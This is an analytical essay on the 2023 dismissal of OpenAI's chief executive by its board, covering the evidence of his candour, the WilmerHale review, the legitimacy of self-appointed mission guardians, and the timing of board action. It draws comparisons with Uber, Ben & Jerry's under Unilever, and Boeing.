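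There is a good deal of evidence for the second step. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied, misled or deceived people. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She also said that others at the company were copying his dishonesty, which she called a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). If so, the directors could not resolve their doubts simply by asking other managers.

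At trial, Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Even if he is right, a chief executive who reports three safety approvals when there was one has misinformed the board, whether dishonestly or carelessly. His intentions matter more to the choice of remedy, because better procedures may help a careless manager, but a dishonest one may find ways around them. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle the matter. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

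The third step is too strong. Unreliable information makes oversight harder, but directors can check what they hear. When Altman said the DSB had approved three features, Toner discovered that it had not. Omissions are more dangerous here than false statements, because a director cannot easily ask about something nobody has told her about, such as the test in India. The more a company's risks lie in unreported events, the closer its directors come to being unable to do their job.

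The last step is the hardest to defend, because the board had milder options. It could have required the DSB to report its decisions directly to the directors, and told safety staff and lawyers to report their concerns the same way. It could have given Altman a written warning, or hired a law firm to investigate while he stayed in his job or took leave. After the crisis, OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees. The old directors could have taken any of these steps by majority vote.

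In the directors' defence, such measures work only if the chief executive tolerates them. A hotline is little use if employees believe he will find out who called. Sutskever testified that he kept his complaints from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". After the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call recalled him replying that he could not change his personality, though Altman told the New Yorker he did not remember saying it.

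If the directors had heard that remark before they dismissed Altman, it might have persuaded people that warnings were pointless. Instead, they could describe years of frustration but could not point to a formal warning he had ignored or an investigation he had obstructed. The candour argument gave them a good reason to intervene, but to justify dismissal they also needed to show why closer supervision would fail.

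### How Sutskever built the case

The main written evidence was a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He had already told the directors this. He testified that he wanted them to know about this behaviour and that he thought firing Altman was appropriate. He confirmed at trial that he had written the memo.

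The memo relied heavily on Murati's screenshots. It also named other people who could have confirmed or corrected her account, but Sutskever did not contact them. He did not ask Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion was at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, whether Altman had misreported it. He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, what had happened there. As far as he knew, no director spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether they had.

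Some of the claims had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap before it reached the directors. When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

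In his deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. But when asked whether he had learned anything that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

The memo deserves some weight as evidence. A screenshot of a message between Altman and Brockman is direct evidence of what they wrote, whoever supplied it, and Sutskever knew first-hand of the conflicting promises to him and Pachocki. He had his own reasons for wanting a change, having considered Altman's removal for at least a year. But he had little to gain from standing by his accusations when he testified, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

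The bigger problem is how to weigh the incidents together. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in the memos but did find "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Many small incidents can make a strong case if different people noticed them separately, but if one person selected most of them, that person's misunderstanding or grudge could affect them all. Murati also did not reach the directors' conclusion. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification.

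The directors did have evidence that did not come from Murati. Toner's discovery about GPT-4, the corridor conversation about India and the surprise over ChatGPT all concerned what Altman had told the board, which was central to the candour argument. Later reporting added an account from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. He wrote in his notes that Altman had denied that a clause in the 2019 Microsoft deal existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei is now a competitor, but his notes describe events several years before Sutskever's memo.

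Accounts of the memo's length differ, probably because some include a second memo. The New Yorker reports about 70 pages, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes that these cover both Altman and Brockman. The 52-page document shown to Sutskever in his deposition was about Altman. He testified that he also wrote a similar one about Brockman and sent it to the board.

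### The WilmerHale review

The new board's review gave outsiders their first chance to learn whether the old directors had been right. OpenAI said Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, which was far more work than the old board had done before it acted.

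In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems, and they acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

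The finding on product safety rules out a dangerous product as the reason for the dismissal. It does not contradict Toner, who had complained of dishonesty towards the board, a subject missing from WilmerHale's list. The firm also found that the board's public statement, which charged that Altman had not been candid, accurately gave the directors' reasons. That means the directors were sincere, but it does not establish whether the charge was true.

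WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal. Conduct mandates removal only if no reasonable board could keep the person, and most dismissals of chief executives would fail that test. The published findings are therefore consistent with the view that his conduct justified dismissal without requiring it, and with the view that the directors overreacted.

Readers could not choose between the two because OpenAI published only the summary. Gerut (2024) observed in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. A fuller written report may not exist. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's findings, says the investigation did not produce a written one. OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several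 times, which is consistent with a review delivered orally.

Altman told the New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the magazine that questions about the review might require another investigation. thezvi called the investigation "mostly fake" because he thought it had looked for possible crimes and ignored the wider pattern. He has long argued that Altman deserved to be fired, and the number of interviews and documents suggests that the lawyers did real work. But without a report, outsiders cannot tell which allegations they tested.

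The committee's position also made its findings harder to trust. Altman testified that he agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one came in that "would work with me". Taylor and Summers owed their seats to that settlement, and a finding that the dismissal was justified would have undermined it. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. A written report setting out the evidence on each allegation would have let readers judge the investigation without having to trust the people who commissioned it.

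### Uber investigated first

Uber, the ride-hailing company, commissioned investigations before its chief executive left. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote publicly that she had been sexually harassed at the company and that managers had failed to act on her complaints. Uber hired two law firms. Perkins Coie examined 215 staff complaints, and Uber dismissed more than 20 people. A Covington & Burling team led by Eric Holder, the former US attorney general, reviewed Uber's culture and management.

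In June the board unanimously adopted Holder's recommendations, the first of which was to give some of the duties of Travis Kalanick, the founder and chief executive, to other people. Uber published the recommendations but not the full findings. Kalanick announced on 13 June that he was taking leave. A week later five major investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded his resignation. He resigned as chief executive that day but kept his board seat.

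The investigations did not remove Kalanick, and Holder had not recommended his dismissal. The investors who acted against him had money and votes, and they were also reacting to other scandals and lawsuits. But by then hundreds of employees had spoken, outside lawyers had examined their complaints, and the board had agreed that Kalanick had too much power, so nobody could say that the complaints came from a few hostile executives.

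An investigation can go ahead under a powerful chief executive, as Uber's did while Kalanick had great voting power and remained in office. But Fowler had made her complaint public, so ending the inquiry would have caused another scandal. Sutskever's complaints were secret, so OpenAI's directors could not count on that protection. They also needed evidence about safety reviews and statements to the board, and fewer employees would have seen these than had seen harassment at Uber.

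### How much proof is enough

Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Neither standard suits an oversight body facing a severe but uncertain harm. If directors waited until a catastrophe was more likely than not, they would accept risks that nobody would accept from an airline. But if any frightening accusation were enough, a rival could get a chief executive removed by spreading a rumour.

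A simple calculation helps to show what should matter. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is justified, *L* the loss if it is justified and nobody acts, *r* the share of that loss the intervention would prevent, and *C* the cost of intervening. The intervention is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a safety concern, if right, would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Delaying a release would prevent half that loss but cause a loss of 10, so the delay is worthwhile if the concern has more than a 2% chance of being right. Dismissing the chief executive would also prevent half the loss but cause a loss of 200, which raises the threshold to 40%. If there is an even chance that employees and investors will reverse the dismissal, it can be expected to prevent only a quarter of the loss, and the threshold rises to 80%. These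 numbers are invented, but they show why directors need better evidence for a dismissal than for a delay, and better evidence still if the dismissal may be reversed.

The calculation can be abused, because if someone sets the loss at human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any action. Directors should therefore have to explain how their intervention would reduce the danger and account for the chance that it makes things worse, for instance if staff leave to do the same work at a less careful company. They also need some reason for their estimate of *p* other than the size of the disaster they fear.

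A credible but unconfirmed complaint should be enough for an oversight body to demand documents or start an inquiry, since this causes little disruption and helps it judge whether the complaint is true. A specific, documented concern about a model should be enough to delay its release while experts investigate. Before dismissing a chief executive, the body should have evidence from several people who did not rely on each other, the chief executive's answer to that evidence, and a reason why lesser measures would not work. If waiting for an answer is too dangerous, the body can suspend the chief executive while it investigates.

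OpenAI's directors met part of that standard. They had been misinformed themselves, and a senior scientist and the chief technology officer had separately described similar behaviour to them. But they did not have Altman's answer, and they had not settled some facts that they could have checked. Toner had already found out which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved, and the directors could have tried to find out in the same way whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review.

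## Whether unelected overseers have the right to decide

Stronger evidence would have answered only some of the criticism of OpenAI's directors. No investor, employee or voter had chosen them, because the nonprofit's board elected its own members. Someone can accept that the four directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and even that they had good grounds, and still ask what gave them the right to decide.

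### Four sources of legitimacy

Overseers can justify their power in four ways. The first is a mandate that the people affected accepted in advance, as when investors put in money knowing that this body could overrule the company's leaders on this kind of question. The second is a fair procedure, in which the overseers followed their own rules, heard the other side and gave reasons. The third is independence and competence, meaning that they had nothing to gain from the decision and knew enough to make it. The fourth is that the decision had good results.

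Overseers can have a mandate to intervene and still follow a flawed procedure. Suppose a trust has clear power to halt the release of a dangerous AI model, and every investor has signed a document confirming this. If the trustees vote by text message to halt a release without opening the test results or speaking to the engineers, the engineers can fairly complain about the procedure.

At another company, an ethics committee has authority only over research projects. It spends three weeks hearing complaints about the finance director, lets him answer each one, and orders his dismissal. The hearing was fair, but the committee had no authority to hold it.

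Outside scientists might find a serious flaw in a model and tell the company's staff to switch the model off. If the scientists had no stake in the company and knew more about the flaw than its board did, the staff would be wise to listen, but the scientists would still have no right to give them orders.

A director who secretly owns shares in a rival could persuade the board to delay a product, and during the delay engineers could find a fault that would have hurt people. Despite the good result, people would not want that director to make the next decision.

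Results also come too late to help much when overseers ask people to accept a decision. Even afterward, if a board halts a release and nothing bad happens, often nobody can tell whether it prevented a disaster or wasted six months. Overseers therefore have to rely on their mandate, their procedure and their own fitness to decide.

### The argument against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make the most developed case against such overseers, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians". They begin with a conflict in the company's design. The company raises money from investors who want a profit, then lets other people decide how much of that profit to give up for a mission.

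The next premise is that mission guardians answer to nobody. Investors in an ordinary company can replace directors who sacrifice too much profit, but mission guardians choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning that they act for others who cannot dismiss them. They may owe fiduciary duties, but those duties allow them to put the mission first.

This would matter less if the company could reward guardians for doing the job well. A company can tie a manager's pay to profits, but "ensuring that AI benefits humanity" is an open-ended goal, and no year-end figure measures the guardians' progress toward it.

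Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, because founders, business partners and staff who own shares push for growth and nothing rewards a guardian for resisting them. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that the freedom that allows it also lets guardians do too much. A guardian can risk the whole company on a doubtful reading of its mission. Fried and Reiter call a failed gamble of this kind "double trouble", because investors lose money and the mission suffers, even by the guardian's own standards.

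Fried and Reiter say it has happened at OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, two of the only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors. At the third, Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the self-appointed bodies that control them need the companies' profits to pay for their charitable work. They also leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors to override.

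The argument shows that guardians can do too much, but they are less free than it implies. OpenAI's directors answered to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce a charity's purposes. Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, resources or political strength to do this well. That worry is reasonable, but even weak supervision is different from none. Their firmest conclusions are about the risk to investors, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom OpenAI's investors cannot remove.

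According to a note under the paper's title, Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. The note does not identify the dispute or the side that engaged him. Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board in the settlement that brought Altman back, is thanked in the paper for his comments. Both facts are reasons to check the paper's account of events against the guardians' own, though neither makes its argument wrong.

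### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it to support progressive causes as well as to make a profit. Its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak by 1999, and the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

To secure the deal, Unilever accepted unusual terms. It would fill only two of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors would be independent, and only they could elect or remove one another. Unilever controlled finances and operations, but the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and it could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

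For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, according to the directors, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not do so until 2022.

A dispute over sales in Israeli settlements ended this arrangement. Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there and apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location.

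On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that Unilever had violated "the spirit and the letter of the acquisition agreement".

Unilever suffered most of the backlash. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly, but it had also just published disappointing financial results, so the boycott does not explain the whole fall. Fried and Reiter also link the affair to the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope. He announced his departure fourteen months later, after a failed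 bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor on Unilever's board.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his sales, but the settlement strengthened his right to make them.

### Lawsuits and the spin-off

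The independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose in consultation with the company. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. But when Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused to consent, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

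The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding money, blocking statements about Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied all of this. By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice cream business, and in December 2025 Ben & Jerry's became part of a separate company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever spun off the business at least partly to protect itself from the directors.

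Magnum soon found a way to remove them. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the directors' case. He held that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch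 with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

### The independent directors' side

The directors say that Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's by promising to let other people protect the company's mission, then broke that promise by trying to silence them for doing so. They accuse it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump and of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever says that it censored nobody and that the chief executive resigned voluntarily. Cohen, who supports the directors, said in June 2026 that Magnum was destroying the brand's future in the same way, and Magnum called Ben & Jerry's a "bold voice for social justice" under its ownership, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand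 being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026).

Mittal is suing the companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum has described her conduct as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If true, this would count against her as chair, but it would not settle whether the board had a right to make the decision on Israel.

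The directors have a better case on that question than Fried and Reiter allow. Fried and Reiter say the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and farming, so a position on Israel fell outside it. But the mission statement in the company's articles, which they quote, also included a promise to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". The board also had explicit power over trademark licences. However, the same statement described the mission as "nonpartisan", and in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. People could honestly read the mandate either way, so it was a poor basis for such a divisive decision.

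Fried and Reiter also blame the directors for Zinger's permanent rights, which Unilever gave him. The directors should have seen that Unilever could find a way around them because it ran operations, and they made a serious mistake by announcing a policy they could not carry out. But they failed partly because they had too little power, so their case is an odd example of the danger of giving guardians too much power.

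The directors were also less secure than the paper suggests. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Magnum forced directors out, but reply that the legality of this is disputed and that for more than four years everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable. Castel's ruling, issued three months after the paper, weakens that reply. The directors had wide formal responsibilities but no right to sue on the company's behalf to protect their seats.

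### How far ice cream can inform AI

The main lesson of the Ben & Jerry's case is that people who accept a mandate cannot know who will hold it twenty years later or what those people will think it covers. In 2000 nobody expected the board's future members to fight Unilever over Israel. An AI company's mission to benefit humanity is an even broader mandate, and its overseers could use it to justify a position on war, employment or elections. A mandate limited to safety and security would be easier to defend, provided that it defined those terms.

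The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is weaker on whether anyone should have such power. Fried and Reiter recognise that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity. If Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing in 2021, the company would have kept selling ice cream in places where they thought it should not, whereas people outside an AI company could die if its overseers do nothing about a dangerous model. It makes sense to accept a greater risk of overreaction when inaction could do so much more harm.

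An AI company's overseers can also give reasons that people with different politics can check. Experts can test whether a model helps people build weapons, even if they disagree about the results, but Ben & Jerry's directors could not have used a laboratory test to decide whether to sell in the West Bank.

OpenAI's directors also had far more power than Ben & Jerry's board, since they could dismiss the chief executive and direct the company's staff, which Ben & Jerry's board could not do.

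### Would anyone else have a better claim?

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors, and they are probably right. But those directors might also have failed to act when they should have. Investors want a return, and many employees of AI companies own shares that gain value as the company grows. Overseers who could lose their seats for angering either group would have the same conflict of interest that a company appoints mission guardians to avoid.

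OpenAI also told every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", that they might lose all their money, and that the mission took precedence over profit. An investor who accepted those terms could not fairly complain merely because the board put the mission first. Unilever had likewise agreed to share power over Ben & Jerry's.

This reply has limits. Investors who accept that a board may sacrifice profit for safety do not have to accept every decision the board says it made for safety, and OpenAI's directors gave them little evidence by which to judge theirs. The reply also does not answer the other half of Fried and Reiter's argument, that guardians may harm the mission itself. Investors' consent does not settle whether the attempt to remove Altman set safety back.

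People outside the company have the strongest reason to object to investor control. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would have owned no shares and had no vote on its release. Somebody inside the company should speak for them. But the public did not choose OpenAI's directors either, and a board cannot represent humanity just by claiming to. The attorneys general have a better claim to speak for the public because they are elected, though only by voters in California and Delaware. Overseers can strengthen their own claim by publishing the reasons for their decisions and letting these officials examine their work.

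The evidence that guardians backfire is also weak. If the three companies were a random sample, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). They are not a random sample, and they differ in almost everything except their governance. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also worked tolerably for two decades before it failed. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that he was not calling OpenAI's directors bad people or saying they had done the wrong thing. Two failures justify planning for another, but they are too few to show that companies should do without such overseers.

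### Were OpenAI's directors independent?

OpenAI's directors had a strong mandate in 2023, but they dismissed Altman without hearing his side, so their legitimacy depended heavily on their fitness to judge him. The three independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial reason to put profit first. But a director without shares can still favour a competitor or have a personal quarrel with the chief executive.

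Critics of Toner point to a paper she published with two colleagues in October 2023 on how governments and companies can show that they intend to keep their promises about AI. As an example, they praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the rush that OpenAI had started by releasing ChatGPT. Altman clashed with Toner over the paper, and Sutskever, who discussed her removal with him, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

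He had a point, because a director who publicly praises a competitor gives staff a reason to doubt her loyalty. But the paper does not show that Toner had a conflict of interest. Her job was to study AI policy, and a director responsible for safety might honestly think her company had released a product too hastily. A more serious problem is that the chief executive had discussed removing her from the board before she voted in November to dismiss him. That gave her a personal reason to want him gone, even if she judged him fairly.

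OpenAI's lawyer raised another possible conflict when she questioned Sutskever. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and so had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. McCauley also had a professional link to Anthropic. Fried and Reiter describe her as a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Distant connections like these are common in a small field, and neither gave a director anything obvious to gain.

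They attracted more attention because the board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in the talks. Sutskever testified that Toner had told the other directors about the proposal, and he remembered her as its strongest supporter among them. Toner has denied his account.

Sutskever placed the talks after Altman's dismissal, so even if he remembered correctly, they do not show that the directors removed Altman to help Anthropic. A board that had just dismissed its chief executive could reasonably ask whether a rival with similar aims might run the company. But the talks would have seemed like confirmation to anyone who already suspected Toner of favouring Anthropic. She could have disclosed her connections and left the negotiations to others.

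The other two directors who voted for the dismissal also had outside or personal interests. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, a service that offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, so OpenAI was both a supplier and a potential rival. Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to avoid a crisis, though he testified that he was not worried about losing the stake. He also had a more awkward interest in how Altman ran the company's research, because he believed Altman had made conflicting promises to him and Pachocki.

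Their competence was also open to question. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters", a criticism that applied to him as well. Toner knew a great deal about AI policy and Sutskever about the technology, but to dismiss a chief executive they also needed to know how to investigate complaints and manage a change of leadership.

A director with a conflict of interest would normally disclose it and let the others vote. In this case that would have kept Altman in his job, because removing him required the votes of all four directors who supported it.

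## When to act: early, late or not at all

The four directors who dismissed Altman needed all four votes. They would have lost before three colleagues left the board in 2023, and they might also have lost if Altman had pushed Toner out that autumn. A board that distrusts its chief executive has to choose both whether and when to act, and waiting can strengthen its position in one way while weakening it in another.

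### Four clocks

Four things change while a board waits, and it helps to treat each as a separate clock.

How long a board can wait depends partly on how soon the harm could happen. If a company plans to release a hazardous AI model on Friday, an inquiry that reports the following Monday is too late to prevent the release. If the worry is that a chief executive will keep misleading the board for years, taking another month to investigate adds little risk.

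Waiting usually helps directors learn whether their concern is justified, because more incidents come to light and more people become willing to talk. But witnesses also leave and forget details over time.

Directors who want to act may gain or lose a majority while they wait, because directors resign, new ones join and allies change their minds.

At a successful young company, waiting tends to weaken the board's position, because the company would lose more if its chief executive left. Each year the chief executive has hired more of the staff, more investors have put in money because they trust the chief executive, and the employees' shares are worth more.

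A board would ideally act when it has strong evidence and enough votes, the company could manage without its leader, and nobody has yet come to harm. These conditions may never all hold at once, in which case directors have to decide which one they can best do without.

### OpenAI's year of waiting

Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been waiting to act against OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial in May 2026, he said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

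A director who wants to remove a chief executive needs a majority, and raising the matter too early mainly warns the chief executive. Waiting for a majority can therefore be reasonable, even if it can sound like a plot. Sutskever could not have carried the vote alone. In *OpenAI*, a commentary on the deposition, Zvi stresses that all the independent directors agreed to the dismissal.

A fairer criticism is that Sutskever did little to prepare during that year. He could have kept a dated record of what he saw himself, but he put his case together only after the independent directors asked for it, so the evidence was not ready when there were finally enough votes to act.

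The independent directors had been collecting their own doubts for longer. Toner described them in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and Fortune reported that she gave this as the reason the board had taken so long to act. If directors judge each incident separately, and each has an excuse, they may never act, however many incidents there are. A written list of the incidents and explanations would have let the directors judge the pattern much sooner and given them something to show other people.

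The directors began receiving evidence faster in October 2023. Toner said that two executives, who had not felt comfortable speaking before, told the directors they could not trust Altman and sent supporting documents. They described "psychological abuse" and said that Altman would not change and that giving him feedback was pointless. According to Toner, the executives later tried to play down these conversations, but they were serious at the time, and the directors discussed them intensively for several weeks.

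Her account partly explains why the board did not try something milder first. She said that the directors had already been working on better board-level structures and processes, and that two senior people were now telling them such efforts would fail. But she did not say what those structures were or how Altman had responded to them, so it is hard to know how seriously the board had tried.

Meanwhile, the directors had reason to fear losing their majority. Toner said that in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal, he began lying to other directors to push her off the board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after Altman's return was announced, argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint one friendly director after another until he controlled the board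 permanently. Gwern thought both sides understood this and so had been unable to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

The vote counts support part of this argument. On a board of six, Altman and Brockman needed two more votes to appoint a director. On a board of five they would have needed only one, and Sutskever had at one point supported Toner's removal. But Altman would have needed four votes to remove her, unless she resigned under pressure. If Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley had stayed together after she left, they would still have had three of the five votes. Gwern was also guessing at Altman's intentions from outside the company. The directors did risk losing their majority, but it was not certain that they would lose it within weeks.

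### The share sale

The timing was bad for OpenAI's board because employees and investors had a lot at stake. ChatGPT had made OpenAI and Altman famous a year earlier. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their shares for cash. Altman said in January 2024 that for many employees their equity was "the great majority of their wealth" (Fortune, 2024).

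Altman said this to praise the staff, who in his view had risked their fortunes by threatening to leave. Toner concluded instead that some employees supported his return because they were about to make a lot of money from the sale. Both could be right, because leaving might have destroyed the value of the employees' shares, while a successful threat to leave would save it.

The directors might have faced less resistance if they had waited for the employees' share sale to close. Employees who had already been paid would have had less to lose from a change of leader, although most would probably still have held some shares. But new investors would then have paid a price that assumed Altman was staying, while the board was secretly preparing to dismiss him. They could have accused the company of hiding important information, and the board would have had difficulty answering that charge while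 dismissing Altman for lack of candour.

The autumn of 2023 may have been the first time the directors had both the votes and the evidence to act against Altman, but by then the company had become very hard to run without him. Acting before ChatGPT would have avoided this problem, because he was less famous and the employees' shares were worth far less. But the board then had a majority friendly to him, and the two executives had not come forward.

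The safety risk, by contrast, was not urgent. The directors hurried because they might lose their majority or their secrecy. A few more weeks of investigation would probably have added little danger, though the directors might have lost the chance to act at all.

### Secrecy and speed

Toner said in the same interview that the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. They believed that as soon as Altman suspected their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board and prevent a vote.

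The fear was reasonable, because Altman needed to change only one of the four directors' minds. Sutskever did change sides within three days of the dismissal, and if he had done so before the vote, the board would not have dismissed Altman.

But secrecy limits how well a board can prepare. Anyone it consults might tell the chief executive, so it avoids people whose cooperation it will need the next day. According to the summary OpenAI published, the WilmerHale review found that the board had not warned key stakeholders and had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

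The directors seriously misjudged the dependence clock, and because of the secrecy almost nobody could correct them. They might have learned that much of the staff would side with Altman if they had talked to a few trusted senior employees, but Altman might also have heard about the conversation by that evening.

The directors spent weeks deciding whether Altman should go and were careful to protect the vote, which was the part of the plan that worked. They seem to have spent far less time on what would happen after he went. This helps reconcile Toner's description of the directors as very careful and deliberate with Sutskever's complaint that the process was rushed.

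Any board can do some of its preparation openly. It can name an emergency successor, keep an outside law firm available and agree on who would call the main investors if the chief executive suddenly left. These plans need not suggest distrust, because any chief executive can fall ill or have an accident. If OpenAI's board had made them in the spring of 2023, it would have had much less to arrange in secret in November.

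Suspending Altman during an investigation would also have kept the advantage of surprise. Employees might have revolted against a suspension too, but they would have found it harder to demand that the whole board resign over an unfinished inquiry.

### Boeing waited until after the second crash

Boeing's directors made the opposite mistake and acted too late. On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. The board removed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, as chairman in October 2019, but did not dismiss him until 23 December, a week after Boeing announced it would suspend production of the 737 MAX.

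By then the decision to remove Muilenburg was easy to defend. Everyone could see the evidence, and David Calhoun, who had taken over as chair, was available to run the company. Staff did not revolt to bring Muilenburg back. But the removal came too late to help the 346 people who had died.

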